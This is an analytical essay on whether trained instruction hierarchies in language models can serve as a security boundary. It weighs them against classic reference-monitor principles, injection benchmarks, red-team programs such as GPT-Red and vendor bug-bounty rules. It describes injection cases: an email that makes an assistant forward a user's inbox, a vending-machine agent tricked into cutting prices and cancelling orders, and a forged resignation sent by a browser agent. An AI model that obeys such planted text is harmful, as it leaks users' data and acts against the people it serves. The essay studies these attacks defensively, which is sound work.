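# Whether Learned Instruction Hierarchies Can Serve as a Security Boundary

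## What is a learned instruction hierarchy, and what is a security boundary?

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a language model's input. The ranking determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict, such as those from the company that built an application, the person using it, or a web page the model opened. In a learned instruction hierarchy, the model follows the ranking because its developer trained it to, and no separate program enforces it. A security boundary, an older idea from computer security, is a separation between levels of trust that a system is meant to enforce against attackers, like the one that keeps one user of a shared computer from accessing another user's files. Many language models now work as agents, using tools to send email, run code and browse the web, so whether a learned hierarchy can serve as a security boundary has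 become a practical question.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. An application assembles that sequence from several sources. The developer writes instructions in advance, usually called a system message or developer message. The user types a message. If the model has tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, their output is added too. For example, in OpenAI's software package for harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models, a program creates the system, developer and user messages as separate objects, and one function call then turns the whole conversation into a single list of tokens.

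Only role labels remain of the separation, which are special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and what kind of source it came from. A developer message and a tool result are different types of data in the program that assembled the conversation, but in the model's input only a few extra tokens mark the difference. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) describes the result as uniform architectural privilege. Attention, the mechanism through which earlier tokens influence later ones, has no built-in rule that makes text under a tool label count for less. Some designs, including the one in that paper, add a signal of rank to every token, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

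### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that makes a model act against a more trusted one. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) introduces it with the example of an email assistant. The developer lets a model read, send and forward messages. The user asks for the latest email, which came from a stranger. After a harmless line about a meeting, the email contains an instruction to forward the entire inbox to the stranger's address. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the user's private mail without breaking into the account.

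This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might try to make the same assistant disclose the developer's confidential instructions or do work that the developer ruled out. A direct injection mostly harms the developer, while an indirect one lets an outsider harm a user who has done nothing unusual. Jailbreaks, which try to get past the safety behavior trained into a model, overlap with both, but they often don't conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation.

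### The ranking and how a model learns it

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attributed these attacks to models' lack of privilege levels. They argued that models at the time often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. They proposed giving system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs.

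The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that agree with the higher ones, since an assistant that disregarded everything below the top would be useless. Wallace and colleagues call an instruction aligned if it shares the goals and constraints of those above it. For example, if the developer has set up a bot to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction either opposes a higher one (an order to sell a car for one dollar) or is unrelated to it (a question about fluid dynamics). The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and refuse where ignoring it leaves no way to proceed. So the email assistant should read out the stranger's message, forward nothing, and carry on. The rule is simple to write down, but applying it takes judgment about what the developer and the user would have wanted, whereas enforcing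 file permissions takes no such judgment.

Wallace and colleagues generated training conversations with both aligned and misaligned instructions. For the aligned examples, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For the misaligned examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote injections into search results. The team treated every instruction found while browsing as misaligned, a simplification they said should be refined. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's preferences between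 answers.

The trained model resisted attacks better than a comparison model on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from its training. It also did better than a model that was only given the ranking in its system message, which is why the hierarchy is called *learned*. Training also made it refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful adversaries and left open whether language models could become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

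The model used in that 2024 work has since been superseded, but the idea remains in use, with more levels of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* condenses the ordering in an earlier version to platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. For example, a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request, but it should not help a user build a bomb, because no user or developer can override that limit.

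Most conflicts the hierarchy has to settle involve no attacker. In one OpenAI test case, the developer tells a bot to answer with exactly one haiku, no matter what, and the user asks for three to choose from. The correct response is one haiku. A model can handle thousands of cases like this and still fail when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, and only cases with such an attacker bear on security.

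Bolliger and Jäger give the general form of an instruction hierarchy, with k levels numbered from L₀, the most privileged, to L₍ₖ₋₁₎. For any two levels Lᵢ and Lⱼ with i < j, the model must follow Lᵢ if their instructions conflict and both if they are compatible. There are k(k−1)/2 such pairs, so their five-level version (platform rules, developer prompt, per-user settings, user message, tool output) requires a model to get ten relations right. Their training method uses pairs of replies, one obeying the higher level and one obeying the lower, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. It requires a wider margin when the levels are further apart or the overridden instruction ranks higher. Such training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, and much of the later argument concerns how much that matters for security.

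A model can also learn to defer to privileged role labels without deliberate training, just from patterns in its data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much of the text in modern training data consists of conversations with labeled roles, in which models nearly always obey the text under the privileged labels.

### What computer security asks of a boundary

In 1972 the US Air Force had a problem similar to the email assistant's. It wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this. The panel focused on the threat of a malicious user with legitimate access who tries to subvert the system's controls. Computers at the time had controls, but their designers had meant them to contain accidents and had dismissed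 deliberate attack as unrealistic.

The panel recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is easiest to picture as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

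- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check no longer needs to pass it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

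Anderson then applied this standard to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would, but this check was not always invoked. Programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Counting the supervisor as part of the mechanism would not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. As for tampering, several teams had already broken into the system.

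Anderson concluded from those break-in exercises that a team of friendly attackers can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security remains unknown. This is directly relevant to how people test language models today.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned experience of this kind into design principles that engineers still cite. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Least privilege means that each program and user has only the permissions the job requires. An email assistant that only summarizes messages does not need a forwarding function, and without one it cannot carry out the stranger's instruction to forward mail. Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that protection mechanisms in particular should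 be small and simple because normal users do not look for improper ways in, so normal use does not reveal errors in these mechanisms.

The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. MITRE, a research organization that works for the US government, defined it in a document for the Department of Defense as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. Anything outside the base can misbehave without breaking the security policy, so designers try to keep the base small. For an agent, most of the dispute is over what to put in the base. If the email assistant's only protection is its training, the model is part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone intended that.

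A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a computing company. The company had given its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write usage statistics into the compiler's own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. Hardy argued that the compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using at a given moment.

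The email assistant is in much the same position. It has the user's full authority over the mailbox while it processes a stranger's text, and a request to forward the inbox reaches the mail server in the same form whoever prompted it. Hardy's compiler, however, did exactly what its code specified, and he could fix the fault by making each request carry its own authority. The assistant's confusion arises inside a computation that nobody wrote line by line.

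Companies that sell software use a more practical standard than Anderson's strict one. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The classic example is the separation between kernel mode and user mode, which Wallace and colleagues used in their analogy. If a researcher reports a severe enough flaw that lets someone cross a boundary, Microsoft intends to issue a fix. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft names it as one.

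Microsoft keeps a separate list of defense-in-depth features, which are safeguards used together so that the failure of one does not by itself compromise the system. The list includes User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes, and address space layout randomization, which makes the location of programs in memory hard to predict. These features may have limitations by design, and by default Microsoft does not issue a security update when someone bypasses one. Microsoft reasons that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other technique, such as deceiving the user. That reasoning holds only when the system also has a security boundary, and an email assistant with full access to the mailbox and no control besides a learned instruction hierarchy does not have one.

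### The learned hierarchy against Anderson's requirements

By a check that is always invoked, Anderson meant a distinct comparison between each requested action and a list of permissions. A trained model has no separate step for that comparison. A learned hierarchy can still seem to meet the requirement, because the model processes every token and composes every tool call, so the parameters adjusted in training affect every action the email assistant takes. However, how strongly the ranking of instructions shapes the output can vary with the input.

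Saltzer and Schroeder's demand for a foolproof way to identify sources makes it harder for a learned hierarchy to qualify as a security boundary. The surrounding software can attach role labels reliably, and *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labeling as a security requirement because a model gives more weight to text under a privileged label. But the label also has to affect how the model represents the text internally. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by placing identical passages of ordinary web text under different role labels and building probes, small detectors that read the model's internal state, to detect the label's effect alone. When a text's style and label indicated different roles, style dominated. The model internally represented injected text that sounded like a trusted role as having that role's standing, even though the label was correct.

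Whether a model is tamper-resistant depends on what counts as tampering. A stranger's email cannot change a deployed model's parameters, but the model processes the email in the same computation that decides whether to obey it. That alone does not disqualify the model as a reference monitor, because every reference monitor takes in hostile requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an operating system's kernel has to handle arbitrary calls from a hostile program safely. The difference is that a kernel's designers specify how a request may affect the decision, and nobody has specified that for the text of an email.

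The learned hierarchy looks weakest on verifiability. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze. The model that Bolliger and Jäger trained is small by current standards but has eight billion parameters, and reading them individually would not show how it will handle the next email. The evidence that a learned hierarchy works comes from tests, and by Anderson's argument, a test that finds no flaw does not show that none exists.

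One can still argue that a learned hierarchy could serve as a security boundary. Anderson found that every commercial system of the time fell short too, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Microsoft's criteria require a commitment to treat a crossing as a flaw and try to fix it, not a proof. By that standard, a developer could declare its learned hierarchy a boundary, provided it was prepared to take responsibility for every successful injection and knew how to repair the model afterwards.

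## How reliably do trained models keep to the hierarchy?

A developer that declared its learned hierarchy a security boundary would be responsible for every successful injection, so it matters how often injections succeed. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 75%, sometimes for the same model, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Static tests use a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance. In adaptive tests, the testers revise their attacks after seeing how the model responds, as a determined attacker would. Tests also differ in how many attempts they allow and whether other safeguards run alongside the model.

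Static tests have often made defenses look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. These included filters and special prompts as well as trained models, so the result doesn't measure learned hierarchies in particular. Still, it is a good reason to check whether any low attack success rate came from a test in which the attacker could adapt.

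### Training on conflicts that a program can grade

In *IH-Challenge* (March 2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy. In this method, the model produces several replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

They first stated the hierarchy as an exact rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets of replies that satisfy the instructions at each level, starting from the most privileged. The set of acceptable replies then shrinks level by level:

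Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

In the second case, the model disregards the lower-ranked instruction. Taken literally, this rule would not protect the email assistant from the stranger's message. The user asked to hear the latest email and set no limit on forwarding, so a reply that reads the email out and also forwards the inbox follows the instructions at every level. Protection also depends on the Model Spec's default of ignoring untrusted data.

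Each training task consists of a privileged instruction, an empty slot for a less privileged message, and a short program that checks the model's reply. The instructions are deliberately simple, such as to use a certain word, reply in a certain format or keep a PIN secret, so if the model fails, the cause is probably the conflict between the two messages rather than the difficulty of the task. Grading by program avoids the need for a language model judge, which the model in training might learn to fool. One family of tasks penalizes refusals of harmless requests that look forbidden. Without these tasks, the model could score well by refusing anything suspicious.

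A second language model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a message to fill the empty slot. It tests the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, checks whether the attack worked, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. The attacker doesn't learn between tasks, but its attacks still get harder during training because it tests them on a model that is improving.

The table gives some of the scores before and after training. Robustness is the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

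| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness, OpenAI's static test of injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| Robustness, CyberSecEval 2 (a public benchmark that includes injections) | 88% | 91% |
| Robustness, user against developer on TensorTrust (a public benchmark) | 76% | 91% |
| Robustness, developer against system message | 86% | 86% |
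| Success on harmless tasks that resemble forbidden ones | 79% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The training carried over to situations unlike the practice tasks. With a safety policy in the system message, for example, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Training also made ordinary conversation slightly worse. The gains varied across pairs of levels, with no improvement in handling conflicts between the developer and the system message.

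The perfect score in the second row comes from a static test. Guo and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which they paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models and refine their attempts. Each combination of model and task type carried a bounty, usually $510, which the successful attackers split. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, averaging about 33 attempts per task. They succeeded on 11.7% against the trained model, despite averaging about 52 attempts per task. The success rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the first copy's replies for violations.

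Training cut the workers' success by two thirds. But the workers, who had ordinary and varied backgrounds, still succeeded on more than one task in nine against a model that had blocked every attack in the static injection test. The comparison isn't exact, because the workers attacked the simpler practice tasks, whereas the static test used agents with tools.

In a final experiment, the team froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to improve an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily as the attacker trained. Checking the model's replies slowed the rise. Because the defending model didn't change, the low initial rate reflected the attacker's skill at that point as much as the model's robustness.

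### Training attacker and defender together

Guo and colleagues closed by asking what would happen if the attacker and defender trained at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a large version of that experiment. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use.

GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models train against each other through self-play in simulated settings. Each setting specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn one when they both resist the attack and finish their original task, because a defender that did nothing would be hard to attack but useless. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.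 OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by rebuilding the scenarios of a public injection competition organized by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Human testers and GPT-Red independently devised attacks on GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Anyone who tested GPT-5.1 only with human attackers would have badly underestimated how vulnerable it was.

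GPT-Red also worked outside simulations. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulated copy, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the live agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models. The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of direct attack whose success rate reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and attributes the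 gains to better resistance rather than more refusals.

The 0.05% figure warrants some caution because it measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. OpenAI tested in settings it had kept out of training, which guards against memorized answers, but a different attacker might have found different weaknesses. GPT-Red had also stopped learning before it was tested against GPT-5.6. In the IH-Challenge experiment, an attacker kept improving as it trained against a frozen model, so a version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 Sol would probably do better than 0.05%.

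GPT-Red's own training was also uneven. It had less training on settings that mix text with other media and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge in the technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026). Low failure rates against GPT-Red are therefore weaker evidence about those kinds of attack.

### The latest scores

Developers publish most of their injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's cards report direct and indirect injection separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update to the GPT-5.6 card put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, about 75 times as high. The family's two cheaper, less capable models did slightly better on indirect attacks, with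 failure rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures are averages over single attempts. OpenAI has since released a newer generation, described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

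*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, the lower-cost alternative to Astra, scores 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second number is less certain because Cross takes it from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. If it is right, Sol and Astra resist hostile users equally well, but Sol fails about 14 times as often when the hostile text arrives in a web page or an email. The direct score therefore wouldn't help a company choose between them for an agent that reads email.

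Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, has built a benchmark of 1,810 indirect attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. It estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. According to OpenAI, that chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. About a month earlier, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

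From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, failures fell about 18-fold on OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. The 15 tries allowed in Gray Swan's test don't explain the difference. If the tries were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to failure rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per try, still only a three- to fourfold fall. A likelier explanation is that Astra trained against attacks from the GPT-Red program, which also supplies the attacks in OpenAI's test.

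In another test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of samples, although it resisted more than 96% of the attacks in OpenAI's main indirect test, so its resistance to one kind of hostile text was a poor guide to its resistance to another. GPT-6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 11% of samples and Astra in none. These rates are not typical of ordinary use, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior.

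### What a score of zero shows

Several recent tests recorded no successful attacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports none in 129 browser scenarios. Such results limit how high the true success rate is likely to be, but they do not show that it is zero.

Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make a run of n failures rarer still. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

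p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 129, the limit is about 2.3%. If attacks succeeded at that rate, or in about one scenario in 44, a tester who tried 129 scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Test with no successful attack | Number of trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser use | 129 scenarios | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | 1.5% |
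| OpenAI's dots, counted by attempt | 2,638 attempts | 0.11% |
| OpenAI's dots, counted by series of attempts | 100 series | 3.0% |

The last two rows describe a single experiment. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI runs on Astra, and they read new email on the user's behalf. To test them, OpenAI had an internal version of GPT-Red write a malicious email, observe the agent's response, and refine the email over a series of attempts. None of the 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such series succeeded.

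It is safer to treat each series of attempts as one trial, because the formula assumes that trials are independent, and attempts within a series are refinements of one email that tend to succeed or fail together. Counted this way, a series, which averages 26 attempts, probably succeeds less than 3.0% of the time. This is a much weaker result than the limit of 0.11% per attempt that comes from counting every attempt as a separate trial.

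OpenAI also sent dots 500 emails in each of 100 runs, and 166 of the emails in each run were attacks. Again, no attack succeeded. The attacks totaled 16,600, but the same caution applies, because all the emails in a run went to one agent doing one set of tasks. Counted by run, the upper limit on the success rate is again 3.0%.

Using the upper limit to predict real attacks also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, and better statistics can't remove that assumption. The limit applies to the average success rate of attacks drawn from the same source as the sample. A real attacker doesn't draw at random from that source, and will look for attacks the testers left out.

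The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. The coding result supports an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate in that environment, but the limit doesn't apply to the graphical interface.

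Dots are a milder case. Besides running automated tests, OpenAI asked skilled human testers to attack dots in realistic workplaces, often by impersonating colleagues or online services. Many attacks failed, including every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to an outside one. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked the user for permission. OpenAI changed its policies in response and said it was still working on known vulnerabilities, most of which took considerable preparation to exploit and were hard to reproduce. The automated tests, in which thousands of attacks failed, had not covered these problems.

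### Progress since 2024, and comparisons between vendors

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model with hierarchy training. He concluded that the training had little effect on common injection techniques, as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. But familiar attacks now rarely work on the leading models on the first try, and OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models all score near the top.

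Training models to resist attacks also reduces their usefulness less than it once did. Hierarchy training in 2024 made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse some harmless requests. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini did better on harmless requests built from IH-Challenge's own practice tasks and only one point worse on those from TensorTrust. Adaptive attacks also succeed less often, with the rate among paid attackers falling from 36.2% to 11.7%, but success rates remain far from zero. An attacker who can try many times, or who finds a type of attack that training neglected, still has a reasonable chance against most of the models for which results exist.

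Progress is easiest to judge when one tester runs the same attacks on an old and a new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Comparing companies is harder, and several tempting comparisons are invalid:

- **Astra's 99.79% against Opus 5's 2.0%.** The first is the share of single attempts that failed, and the second is the chance that at least one of 15 succeeded. Subtracting one from 100 does not make them comparable.
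- **OpenAI's internal scores against any other company's internal scores.** OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, which other companies can't use. Its models have trained against such attacks and competitors' models have not, so even a shared test built from them would favor OpenAI.
- **A model alone against a model with safeguards.** For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts by more than 20 percentage points, so a company could appear to lead simply by including them.

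The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) are closer to a fair comparison, since both involve an outside tester and 15 tries. Opus 5 appears to have been harder to hijack. But the two companies published the results more than a month apart, and Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks. The ranking holds only if both models faced the same attacks with equivalent safeguards.

Wizwand's public leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* compares several companies' models on LivePI, an indirect injection benchmark. In May 2026 it listed overall attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates can fairly rank the four models on that benchmark, but they can't predict how often any of them will fail in a particular product, as the results for Opus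 4.6 in coding and on a graphical interface show.

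## Do developers and security agencies treat it as a boundary?

Under Microsoft's criteria for Windows, a separation counts as a security boundary if the company commits to fixing serious violations of it. Attack success rates don't show whether a company has made that commitment. For prompt injection, the evidence is what companies promise researchers who report an attack, and what they then fix.

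Companies make most of these promises in the rules of their bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that flaws in AI systems often involve probabilistic behavior and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

### What the rules accept

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new program accepts reports that involve a real risk of abuse even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's May 2026 policy limits its program to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Google launched a reward program for AI flaws in October 2025 (OODA Loop, *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*; SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).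 As of November 2024, Microsoft sorted reports using a severity table for AI systems.

| Company | Injection that steals data or triggers a harmful action | Other manipulation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted as a safety issue if it works at least half the time | Jailbreaks excluded |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned in the written rules | Jailbreaks and harmful answers excluded |
| Google | Rewarded | Prompt injection as such excluded |
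| Microsoft | Critical if the victim does nothing, Important if the victim has to click | Content issue, handled separately |

None of the four commits itself to treating a model's obedience to the wrong text as a security flaw in its own right. Microsoft's table shows this most clearly, because its example of prompt injection is a failure of the instruction hierarchy, in which the model wrongly prioritizes untrusted text that contradicts the system prompt. That failure is a critical vulnerability if it makes the email assistant forward the inbox, but a content issue if it only makes the assistant write a misleading summary. By contrast, a Windows program that gains kernel privileges has crossed a boundary whatever it does next. Microsoft's promise therefore covers the user's data and authority, and the hierarchy matters only as one of the safeguards for them.

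OpenAI's 50% threshold is hard to reconcile with treating the instruction hierarchy as a security boundary. A malicious email that hijacks an assistant one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who sent it to 20 people would have about an 88% chance of hijacking at least one assistant, if the attempts were independent. The threshold has a practical purpose, since engineers struggle to investigate failures they can't reproduce. Still, operating system makers fix race conditions, which attackers can exploit only when two events happen to coincide, even if most attempts fail. OpenAI's staff can also move reports between the two programs, so an injection that exposes a conventional flaw may still be treated as a security issue.

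Anthropic's written rules leave more to interpretation. They exclude problems with the content of a model's responses. That exclusion could cover an injection that changes an answer, but it fits poorly with one that steals a file. Anthropic began accepting reports of such attacks after Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. The rules are clearer about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the prompt that asks a user to approve a command. But if a user turns on automatic acceptance of file edits and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

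Press accounts of Google's reward program seem to disagree about prompt injections. SecurityWeek reported that they are out of scope, while OODA Loop listed two among the qualifying bugs: one that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Most likely, Google pays for harm to a victim and not for the injection itself. Its older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a useful feature and calls for protections against exploitation at scale. The 2025 program combined the rewards for both into one table, so a payment alone no longer shows whether Google considers a bug a vulnerability or an abuse risk.

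### What the companies repair

Some injections do receive a number in CVE, the public catalog of security vulnerabilities. The best-known is EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organization's email and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to act.

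So Microsoft treated this crossing as it would treat the crossing of a security boundary. But the attack depended on weaknesses in the surrounding software as well as on the model following the attacker's instructions. Blocking the route the data took out would have stopped the attack even if Copilot had remained just as easy to mislead. Microsoft's short advisory didn't explain what the company had changed. The CVE number is evidence that Microsoft took responsibility for the leak, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft vouched for the model's ranking of sources.

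The researcher Aonan Guan used other injections to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub, and obtained secret access keys in each case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid him, but none issued a CVE number or a public advisory. GitHub at first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Anthropic raised its severity rating for the problem from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added to the security advice in its documentation.

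Anthropic's May 2026 policy offers the same $100 for reports that lead it to document a risk. Guan was paid in November 2025, perhaps under different rules, but in his case too Anthropic told users about a hazard and did not announce a fix. Security teams use CVE numbers to find vulnerable software, but people running older versions of the three agents had no CVE to warn them.

Anthropic has been more willing to fix ordinary code. Its *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three reported flaws in which Claude Code ran or processed material from a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first. In another case, hidden instructions in a file got Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic added a program that rejects uploads made with credentials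 other than the user's. The program blocks that particular theft without making Claude less likely to obey the hidden instructions.

OpenAI comes closer to servicing the model itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update to the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. An automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning had found a new class of injections. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released it to all Atlas users. The company intends to repeat this process whenever its automated attacker finds something new, and to include techniques it sees real attackers using.

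This is a commitment to respond to crossings, and a defender of the learned hierarchy could fairly compare it to regular software updates. But retraining only makes a class of attacks less likely to work, as it did with the early GPT-Red's attacks, and doesn't rule them out. People wouldn't consider a Windows flaw fixed if even a few percent of attacks still worked after the patch.

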